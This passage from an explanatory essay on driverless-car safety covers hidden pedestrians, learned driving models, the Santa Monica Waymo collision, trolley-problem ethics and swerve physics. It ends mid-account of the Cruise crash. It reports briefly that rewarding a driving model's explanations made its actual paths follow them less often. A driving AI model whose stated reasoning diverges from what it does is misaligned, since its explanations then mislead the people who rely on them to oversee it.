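| 20 m | 30 mph | 21 mph | none |

A car that keeps to these speeds is ready for the child whether or not it recognises the ball, and it is just as ready for a dog or a child with no ball. It only needs to identify which parts of the street are hidden from its sensors, and most driving systems can already do that. In an occupancy grid, for instance, the cells behind a parked van keep an occupancy probability near 50% because no echo has come back from them.

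*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies this reasoning to a pedestrian about to step out between parked vehicles. In its hazard analysis, the fault is that the car, before the collision, simply follows its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. Similarly, Koopman says that human drivers often get through situations they have never met before because they notice that something feels wrong and reduce their exposure to the risk while they work out what to do.

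Slowing down can add little travel time. If a five-kilometre trip includes two kilometres of streets where a child could appear 12 metres ahead, driving those at 22 mph instead of 30 adds less than a minute. But the formula doesn't determine which distance to plan for. A child can also step out three metres ahead, and a car that allowed for this beside every parked vehicle, bus and hedge would drive through town at 9 mph. Other drivers would start overtaking it, which is also dangerous.

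Somebody therefore has to decide how close a child to plan for, and that distance should depend on how likely a child is to be there. It should be different outside a school at half past eight in the morning and on an industrial estate at midnight. A ball makes a child more likely, so it justifies even a cautious car in slowing further than the street would normally require. Moving over also helps, because a child running at 3 metres a second takes a third of a second to cover each extra metre of sideways clearance, which gives a car at 22 mph a little over three more metres of road in which to stop.

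### Learning from recordings

Most end-to-end driving models learn to imitate the recorded vehicle's path. If the recordings include enough drivers slowing down for balls, a model could learn to do the same without representing the hidden hazard. The response would also be fast, because the network would produce it in the same pass as the rest of the driving.

But balls are rare in recordings, and a recorded path contains little information about why the driver took it. If a driver braked for a ball just before a junction, the model may learn to brake for the junction. Even a model that learns the right lesson about balls may not apply it to a riderless scooter rolling into the road.

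In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding reasons to the recordings helps. They collected 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car company, in cities including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A vision-language model rated how difficult each candidate clip was, and people confirmed about 82% of the ones it picked as hard. A clip qualified only if the event changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes, so an odd object alone was not enough. Labels on each clip describe where things are, why the car acted as it did, and how risky the alternatives would have been.

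The researchers then trained the same network several times on the same clips, varying only the labels. They scored the five-second path each version proposed for each test clip. Similarity to the recorded path made up 50% of the base score, progress along the route 30% and comfort 20%. They multiplied the base score by two safety terms, one for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault and one for staying on the drivable surface, so a path that failed on either lost most of its final score.

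A network trained on paths alone scored 65.0 out of 100, and one trained with all three kinds of label scored 73.1. The second network didn't write out any reasoning during this test, so the labels had improved the learned response itself. Much of the gain came from similarity to the recorded path, which rose from 55 to 62. The collision term was already high and rose only from 94.9 to 96.3.

The scoring is not well suited to hidden hazards. Other road users replay their recorded movements, so a hidden child appears only if one did so in the recording. If the recorded car passed parked vehicles at 30 mph and nobody ran out, a path at 22 mph would end up about 17 metres behind after five seconds and lose points for both progress and similarity. The scoring can therefore penalise a model for the caution that follows from the occlusion formula. The overall score also pools many kinds of scene,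 such as road works, poor visibility and encounters with pedestrians, so it does not measure how a model responds to a ball.

Huang and colleagues also asked general vision-language models questions about the clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the risk of alternative actions correctly only 38% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, improved from 45% to 82% after training on the new labels. But even the trained models almost never predicted a road user's movement over the next five seconds to within a metre.

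### Reasoning in words while driving

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation and then chooses a matching path. The model uses images from two front cameras and the car's recent movement to plan about six seconds ahead. NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and labelled 700,000 video segments with reasons.

NVIDIA's labels are stricter than those in earlier datasets, which often included advice such as "be cautious" or listed sunny weather as a cause. Each label must contain a definite driving decision and its visible causes. To prevent hindsight, the labeling software must find those causes in the two seconds of video before the decision. Requiring a definite decision seems sensible for a case like the ball, where the car has to turn "be careful" into a specific speed.

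In one set of tests, the model proposed six paths for each scene, and the researchers measured the distance between the closest one and the path the driver took. On difficult scenes, this distance averaged 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a similar model trained on paths alone. The measure is lenient because a car must commit to one path without knowing which of the six will turn out best.

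The researchers also let the model drive in a simulator built from recordings, where its actions changed what it saw. They chose 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11% of scenes, down from 17%, and came too close to another road user in 3%, down from 4%. That second drop is less than one scene out of 75, and the margins of error were two to three points. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the model's fault, the average distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. On this evidence, reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but it is much less clear that it helped the car avoid people.

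A further experiment shows that better reasoning does not automatically produce better driving. NVIDIA trained the model with rewards, using another AI model to grade its explanations from 0 to 5:

| Rewards used in training | Grade for reasoning | Path matches the reasoning | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
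| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding good explanations alone produced much better explanations, but the car followed them less often and its paths were slightly worse. The car can evidently keep going even when the model's explanation includes the risk that a child may follow the ball. Close encounters became a little rarer. They fell most when NVIDIA directly penalised unsafe paths, although the explanations were no better by then.

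### Too slow for the child

Huang and colleagues trained one version of their network to write out its decision and reasons before planning a path. It scored 70.2, against 70.9 for a version that learned from the same kind of label but wrote nothing. Writing also increased the time per scene from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 23 metres in 1.7 seconds, nearly twice the distance at which the child in the worked example appears.

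Response times vary widely with the model and the hardware. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds for *Alpamayo-R1* in road tests, which is fast enough. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) ran a compressed copy of Alpamayo 1.5, the larger successor to Alpamayo-R1, on a single consumer graphics card, and each answer took between 8.4 and 24 seconds. The model plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so every answer arrived after the period it covered had passed.

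Many designers respond by pairing a fast system with a slow one. Pal's fast planner lists paths that pass a safety check, and the reasoning model picks one whenever it finishes reasoning. In 36 simulated drives, the car followed the default option, keeping to its lane, 91% of the time. Ordinary driving is mostly lane-keeping, so this figure alone does not prove that the reasoning was wasted. The design also includes lower speed caps for school zones, the kind of simple rule that would help with a hidden child, but Pal had not yet switched them on.

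Another approach is to reason only when a scene seems to need it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, built a small network that sends each scene either to a quick decision or to written reasoning. The planner outputs a pair of broad actions, such as "straight" and "decelerate". On 574 test scenes from the same dataset as its training data, it got both actions right 80% of the time, compared with 78% when every scene went through written reasoning. The researchers suggest that long reasoning in an easy scene can lead the model to react to dangers that aren't there.

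They then tested the system on six outside sets of difficult scenes, each with about 100 examples. Average accuracy fell to 65%, and the sorting network sent 25% of the complex scenes to the quick route, compared with under 7% on the original test. A quick decision can still be right, so the 25% is not the share of hazards the planner missed. But the scenes that most needed careful processing were more likely to go without it when they were unfamiliar, which is a serious weakness in a system meant for rare events.

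Results were worst in scenes where the planner had to work out what a traffic sign meant for it. The sorting network sent 39% of these scenes to the quick route, and the planner chose correctly in only 57% of them. Koopman's stop sign, which means one thing on a fixed pole and another in a road worker's hand, requires similar reasoning. So does the ball, because the car has to infer from a familiar object something the image doesn't show.

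One of the rules that Yang and colleagues used in training fits the ball scenario particularly poorly. If the lane is free and the model has identified no signal or critical object, the rule penalises an unexplained decision to slow down as phantom braking. But a careful driver slows down in those conditions when passing a line of parked vans. Another rule helps somewhat by forbidding the car to accelerate when visibility is uncertain, but holding a steady 30 mph past the vans would satisfy both rules.

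*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large vision-language model out of the driving loop. The model describes the hazards in each scene, including occlusions, and a lighter planner takes the descriptions as an extra input. The researchers report that it plans better than several recent rivals, but they prepared the descriptions in advance, so the experiments do not show that a car could get them in time.

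Overall, the results favour using language to train the car over having it generate text while driving. But they come almost entirely from recordings and simulators, and hidden pedestrians are a small part of what the tests measure.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of Friday 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. There were many clues that a child might appear, though no ball. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, mentions that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with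 a child.

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the fullest account, using video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left and drove up the next street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the far side, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight when she had almost crossed its path from the left. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

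Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports an impact speed of under 6 mph. The company says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says this difference demonstrates the safety benefit of its technology.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model compares how quickly a human and a machine react once the child is visible, but leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. He considers it entirely foreseeable that a child would appear between stopped vehicles at that time of day: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff." He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos or taken another route, and pointed out that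 young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records.

He applies the same argument to a Zoox robotaxi that hit the opening door of a parked car six days earlier. Zoox said the collision was unavoidable. A person sitting in a parked car is a warning much like the ball, and a careful driver might have slowed or moved over before the door opened.

The occlusion formula gives a rough idea of how much the speed mattered in Santa Monica. Waymo's account gives speeds but no distances. If the car took half a second to react and then braked at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph would have taken about 7.4 metres, so that is roughly how far ahead the girl was when she appeared. Over the same distance and with the same braking, a driver who hit her at 14 mph would have reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car. The comparison then looks like this:

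| Driver | Speed when the girl appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | hits her at about 6 mph |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 mph | stops nearly a metre short |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | hits her at about 14 mph |
| Attentive human, driving with more care | 13 mph | stops just short |
| Attentive human at the speed limit | 25 mph | hits her at 25 mph, before the brakes act |

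These estimates ignore the extra time a slower car would have given the girl to get clear, but they partly support both sides. Waymo's quick reaction probably made the impact much gentler than a human driver would have managed at the same speed, and many drivers would have been going faster. But a human who had slowed to 13 mph would not have hit her, despite slower reflexes, and Waymo's car would also have missed her if it had been going only about 1 mph slower.

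The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. By the estimate above, the car had left the slower zone less than a second before the girl appeared. If the slower zone had extended a little further, a car obeying the limit would probably have stopped in time.

Koopman contrasts the careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit. The car does not quite fit that description, because it was travelling at 17 mph, well below the limit. But it had recently turned out of a junction, and neither Waymo nor the NTSB explains whether it was holding its speed down because of the school, which would count as caution, or was simply still accelerating. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA said it would examine how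 the software is meant to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times. The NTSB was still investigating in September.

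## Trolley-style dilemmas: choosing between two harms

In a dilemma case, every available manoeuvre harms someone, and the choice of manoeuvre determines who is harmed. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about such cases. The Santa Monica collision was a different kind of edge case. Braking was plainly the right response once the girl appeared, and the dispute is about speed.

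The philosopher Jason Millar invented one of the best-known examples, the tunnel problem, which Roger Crisp discusses on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. A driverless car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders out and blocks the entrance. The car can keep going and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks there is no right answer, so buyers should choose their own "ethics package", within limits. Crisp suspects that there is a right answer but that nobody knows it. He offers an argument for sparing the child. Few people would call it wrong for a driver to give up her own life, while many would call it wrong to kill the child, so self-sacrifice is least likely to be wrong. A reader commented that it isn't self-sacrifice if the car makes the choice, which seems a fair objection.

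The tunnel problem descends from the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley's brakes have failed, and it is heading for five workmen. The driver can steer onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think steering is permissible. Yet most also think a surgeon must not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although the numbers are the same. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is explaining why these judgments differ.

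### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, of 182 to 451 people each, that presented Americans with traffic versions of the trolley problem. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

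Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In a separate survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a rule for other people's cars and 33 as a rule for a car they would buy.

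Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people's cars to minimise deaths but their own to protect them. A government could impose one rule on all cars, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. The researchers worry that regulation could therefore delay the adoption of safer cars and cause more deaths than the rule would prevent.

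That conclusion relies on what people predicted about a product that did not yet exist, just after reading about a version that would kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that such attitudes may not last. The market has also changed. Robotaxi operators choose the software for the whole fleet, so passengers don't compare algorithms. Many people take Waymo's half a million weekly rides without settling whether the car should sacrifice them, although most may never have thought about it.

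### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it cannot save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor clicked to decide which group would die. The software varied nine things:

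- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Varying all these factors at once gives about 26 million possible dilemmas. Each visitor could judge only a tiny fraction of them, but the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If one of the two groups has to die, this means that visitors chose to spare the young about three times in four.

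The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and none of these traits reversed a preference.

Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere. The Southern cluster had stronger preferences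 for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and respondents in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

These results should not be used as instructions for programming a car. Bigman and Gray (2020) point out in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that visitors could not choose equal treatment. In their survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 87.7% saved women over men when they had to choose between them. When participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally.

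The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Someone could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem and run a second survey with more neutral wording, in which support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each preference and could leave it in the middle. Most still favoured the young, but the preference for high-status people disappeared. (The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, although the pattern was similar among visitors who moved them.)

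Both methods suggest that people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or social status, but their answers about age depend on how the researchers ask.

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They knew exactly who was in the road and who would die, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. The example these researchers use to illustrate the website begins with sudden brake failure, which rules out braking, normally the best option.

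### Chances instead of certainties

In 2016 the philosophers Nyholm and Smids argued that trolley cases are a poor model for crashes because their outcomes are certain. The driver in a trolley case knows that five people will die on one track and one on the other, whereas a driverless car has only probabilities. Suppose that braking leaves each of five pedestrians with a 10% chance of dying, because they may jump clear and the impact will be slow, while swerving exposes one cyclist to a 60% chance. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if the car brakes and 0.6 if it swerves. A rule that considered only the number of people at risk would make the car swerve, even though braking has the lower expected number of deaths.

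Another objection is that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes how teachers tell students to set aside the question of who would go to jail, which is one of the first questions people ask after a real crash. Nyholm also reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm argue that a person who recklessly created a danger may fairly bear more of the risk than one who took every precaution. In the standard trolley case, all the potential victims are equally innocent.

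Both complaints are correct about the usual examples, but the examples seem fixable. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that anyone can write a trolley case in which the switch works 80% of the time or the person choosing is legally liable.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, makes an objection that is harder to repair. A driving system doesn't wait for one decisive moment and then choose. Roff expects planners to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The system cannot observe the true state s of the road, so it keeps a "belief", meaning a probability for each possible state. A policy assigns an action a to each belief, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

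E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

r is the reward for an action in a given state, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. If there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, the best action may be to ease off the accelerator. A tenth of a second later she leans forward, the probability rises to 40%, and the car brakes harder. A car that updates ten times a second makes 50 choices in the five seconds before a collision, and most of them affect whether the collision happens.

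Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of trolley-like training examples, each labelled with the right answer, and philosophers have not agreed on the answers. This is a good argument against building a special trolley module. But the reward r still has to rank hitting a pedestrian against hitting a wall, so choosing r still involves a moral judgment. Roff accepts this and wants engineers to be open about how they set such values.

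### Ordinary crossings

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that everyday driving raises more important ethical questions than trolley dilemmas do. In an article for The Conversation, Himmelreich recalls joining a group of Stanford engineers who spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. At a crosswalk, as with the child hidden behind parked cars, somebody has to decide how much safety to give up for mobility. If all cars run the same software, that decision works like a public policy.

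Copying human drivers would not settle the matter. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. An end-to-end model trained on recordings of such drivers could learn the same habit. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* addresses this concern about learning by imitation and proposes training such models to behave like virtuous drivers. It too calls for the debate to move beyond sacrificial dilemmas.

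The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues Sam Anthony and George Alvarez argue that trolley dilemmas are the wrong priority. A driver's main safety goal, they say, is to avoid harm, and improvements in this are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas" (quoted in Keeling, 2019, *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*). Their objection is stronger if such dilemmas hardly ever arise, which depends partly on physics.

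### Brake or swerve

A car brakes and steers through the same four patches of rubber. A tyre can push against the road only so hard, whatever the direction, so braking and sideways acceleration share one limit:

a²(braking) + a²(sideways) ≤ a²(max)

With a limit of 7 m/s², the figure used earlier for hard braking on a dry road, a car braking at 5 m/s² has about 4.9 m/s² left for steering, and a car braking as hard as possible has none.

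Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the car must move 2 metres sideways to miss it. If the car puts all its grip into steering, a sidestep of width w takes

t = √(2w/a) = √(2 × 2/7) ≈ 0.76 seconds

At speed v, the car travels vt forwards in that time. To stop instead, it needs v²/(2a). The two distances are equal when

v = 2√(2wa) ≈ 10.6 m/s, or about 24 mph

Below a certain speed, a car needs less room to stop than to swerve, so swerving gains nothing. Above that speed, the car can be too close to an obstacle to stop but still far enough away to swerve around it.

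| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to sidestep 2 m | Width of the band where only swerving avoids the obstacle | Highest impact speed in the band if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 5.7 m | 6.8 m | none | none |
| 30 mph | 12.8 m | 10.1 m | 3 m | 14 mph |
| 45 mph | 28.9 m | 15.2 m | 14 m | 31 mph |
| 65 mph | 60.3 m | 22.0 m | 38 m | 52 mph |

Both distances are measured from the point where the brakes or steering take effect. A half-second delay adds the same amount to each, so it moves the band further from the obstacle without changing its width. At 30 mph, a car crosses the band in a fifth of a second, and swerving would help only if a pedestrian appeared during that time.

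Even these figures overstate the case for swerving, because the car is still moving sideways at about 12 mph after the sidestep. It needs another 2 metres of sideways room to straighten up, which could put it in the next lane or on the pavement. If it has to finish the whole manoeuvre within 2 metres sideways, the sidestep takes 1.07 seconds and swerving beats braking only above about 33 mph.

The last column of the table matters most in town. Within the band at 30 mph, a car that brakes will hit the person ahead at 14 mph or less. A car that uses all its grip to steer will hit anyone standing to the side at about 30 mph. To justify swerving, its software would have to determine that the faster impact is better than the slower one.

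Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, concludes from tyre grip and the car's limited information that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to such a dilemma. The arithmetic largely supports this for town driving on a dry road, but "always" is too strong. At 65 mph, a car that brakes can still hit the obstacle at 52 mph, and it should change lanes instead if it knows the next lane is empty. If moving half a metre sideways is enough, swerving takes less room than stopping at speeds above about 12 mph. On packed snow with 2 m/s² of grip, the range of distances at which a car at 30 mph has room to swerve 2 metres sideways but not to stop grows from 3 metres to 26, although the car is also more likely to lose control. A car with no brakes, as in the Moral Machine's illustration, cannot follow Davnall's advice.

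Most of these exceptions are not dilemmas, because the car can swerve without hitting anyone. The best candidate for a dilemma is probably a fast road with a stationary car ahead and a motorcyclist alongside. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds that the car should not swerve in this case, because it should swerve only if doing so imposes no risks on others. Lawlor argues this even while assuming that one should divert the trolley in the standard case.

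Himmelreich argues, in Keeling's summary, that a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, and that one travelling fast enough to face a dilemma is unlikely to have enough control to choose. The first claim holds up well against the table, but the second looks weaker on a dry motorway, where a sidestep takes less than a second and the band is more than a second long. The car is more likely to lack knowledge than control, because it may see a distant object as only a few pixels and would have to judge who would be hurt, and how badly, on each path.

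### How often dilemmas happen

There is little good evidence on how often these dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues call their frequency "extremely hard to estimate", since drivers who die cannot report what options they had, and survivors may never have noticed that they had a choice.

*Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, a post on the blog Freewheeling, offers hypothetical arithmetic from Samuel Schwartz instead of data. By some estimates people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so if a dilemma arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. The calculation shows that rare events add up, but the rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles is invented.

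Driverless mileage is still far too small to test a rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about a 2% chance of meeting even one in its first 270 million miles. If it met none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, because a car that met dilemmas that often would have about a 5% chance of getting through 270 million miles without one. Over 12 trillion miles a year, that would be more than 130,000 dilemmas.

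None of the crashes examined so far resembles a tunnel problem. Uber's software in Tempe failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path, Waymo's software underestimated the harm of hitting a utility pole, and in Santa Monica the dispute is over speed. But these few cases are on record partly because something went wrong with perception, prediction or caution, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often dilemmas occur.

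The number of dilemmas also depends on how the term is defined. *Freewheeling* includes any ethically relevant choice between actions that all foreseeably lead to harm, which is much broader than a choice between two certain deaths.

### What unrealistic cases can isolate

Keeling thinks trolley-style dilemmas can be useful however rarely they occur. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law helps to predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an unrealistic dilemma can isolate one moral consideration by holding everything else fixed.

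Keeling uses the method against De Freitas and colleagues. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill several pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling finds this too demanding and concludes that causing a death is morally different from allowing one. Readers who do not share that intuition can reject the conclusion, but the example still shows that people who agree a car should avoid harm can disagree about whether it should kill one person to save several.

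Keeling also has a reply to Nyholm and Smids. Under the standard theory of decisions, the car should choose the action that maximises

Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is the probability that the car assigns to possible situation ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome xᵢ that the action would have in it. Real driving needs the probabilities, and trolley cases are useless for finding them. They help to decide what belongs in u, for example whether killing someone counts as worse than letting someone die. A car needs some such values whether or not it knows the outcome for certain.

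This is a good defence of trolley cases as philosophy, but it does not show that engineers should train cars to handle them. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving. The other wants half the training data to consist of unavoidable accidents, because it is so important to get those right. If the accident examples made the car worse at ordinary driving, or led it into accidents more often, more people would die under the second plan. The programmers might then rightly build a car that, in a very narrow range of cases, hits five people instead of one.

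Engineers would have to measure whether dilemma training has this side effect. But the argument applies to every kind of edge case, because a company has to judge its training by the expected harm across all driving.

### Small risks on every trip

A car doesn't need a dilemma to move danger from one person to another. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues that every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk, and that philosophers have missed this by discussing collisions that are already certain, while engineers have missed it by concentrating on making collisions less likely. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* proposes a calculation that covers both. For every path the car could take, and every road user nearby, the risk is

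risk = probability of collision × estimated harm

Consider a driverless car overtaking a cyclist on a two-way road. It can stay in the middle of its lane or move 30 centimetres towards the oncoming traffic. These invented figures give the results of ten million such manoeuvres, on the assumption that half of all collisions with a cyclist cause a serious injury and a fifth of those with an oncoming car do:

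| Position | Collisions with cyclists | Collisions with oncoming cars | Serious injuries to cyclists | Serious injuries from oncoming collisions | Total serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 cm further out | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Moving out reduces total serious injuries by about a quarter but triples those from oncoming collisions. Both positions result in five collisions overall, so a company that counted only crashes would see no difference between them. The car could instead wait behind the cyclist, which would avoid most of both risks but delay its passengers.

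A single pass doesn't look like a moral dilemma, because the chance of a serious injury is about one in five million and nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. But an operator can move every car in its fleet 30 centimetres with one software update, and over enough passes that changes who gets hurt. The trolley literature is useful again here because engineers have to decide whether only the total risk matters or also who bears it, even before the law limits how much risk they may shift onto people outside the car.

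People may also be more willing to accept a small risk for others than certain death. Participants in a survey by Krügel did not simply try to avoid collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. If that holds outside a survey, the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found between approving of a car and buying it may be less severe in ordinary driving.

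### German rules and what carmakers have said

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules that address dilemmas. According to Awad and colleagues, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The commission also held that the parties who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people not involved in creating them.

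Awad and colleagues warn that the ban on considering age clashes with the strong public preference for saving children, and they predict a backlash when a car sacrifices children. Bigman and Gray's results suggest the clash is smaller, since most of their participants chose equal treatment when it was an option. The protection for uninvolved people may matter more in practice, because it appears to rule out swerving onto the pavement to save somebody in the road. Lawlor also recommends against swerving, and staying in the road is usually the better choice in town on the grip calculation.

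Carmakers have said less about these dilemmas. Nyholm recounts that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners. Business Insider reported this under a headline about Mercedes planning to let its cars kill pedestrians. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that buyers would prefer such a car for themselves but disapprove of other people having one. Industry representatives have more often called the scenarios very unlikely and complained that discussing them holds back innovation.

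The lawyer Bryant Walker Smith suggested a simpler approach in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015). A car should drive carefully enough that most dilemmas never arise, and in an emergency it should follow weighted general rules: slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles and stay in the lane. Smith accepts that these rules will sometimes give a bad result, but thinks this is acceptable in exchange for getting the larger benefits of automation sooner. In the tunnel problem, these rules favour braking hard in the lane.

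## Asking for help, and repairing the fleet after a failure

A driverless car has no driver to decide what to do after it brakes to a halt in its lane, or when its software cannot interpret what is ahead. Depending on the situation, the car can slow down, stop somewhere, or contact remote assistance, people at a distance who advise or direct it.

### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

A fallback is the manoeuvre a self-driving car makes to reach safety when it is damaged or can't interpret its surroundings. In SAE's terms, it ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. A level 4 car must reach that state without a human taking over.

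Slowing from 30 to 15 mph doubles the time before the car reaches an obstacle and cuts its braking distance to a quarter, but this helps only if the car then avoids the obstacle. The safest place to stop depends on the road. Stopping in a quiet street mostly annoys people, but a stopped car on a motorway is a new hazard, because a human driver coming up behind at 65 mph with a 1.5-second reaction time needs about 104 metres to stop. The kerb or hard shoulder is usually better, but to get there the car has to move again when its picture of the surroundings may be wrong.

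### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her still underneath it.

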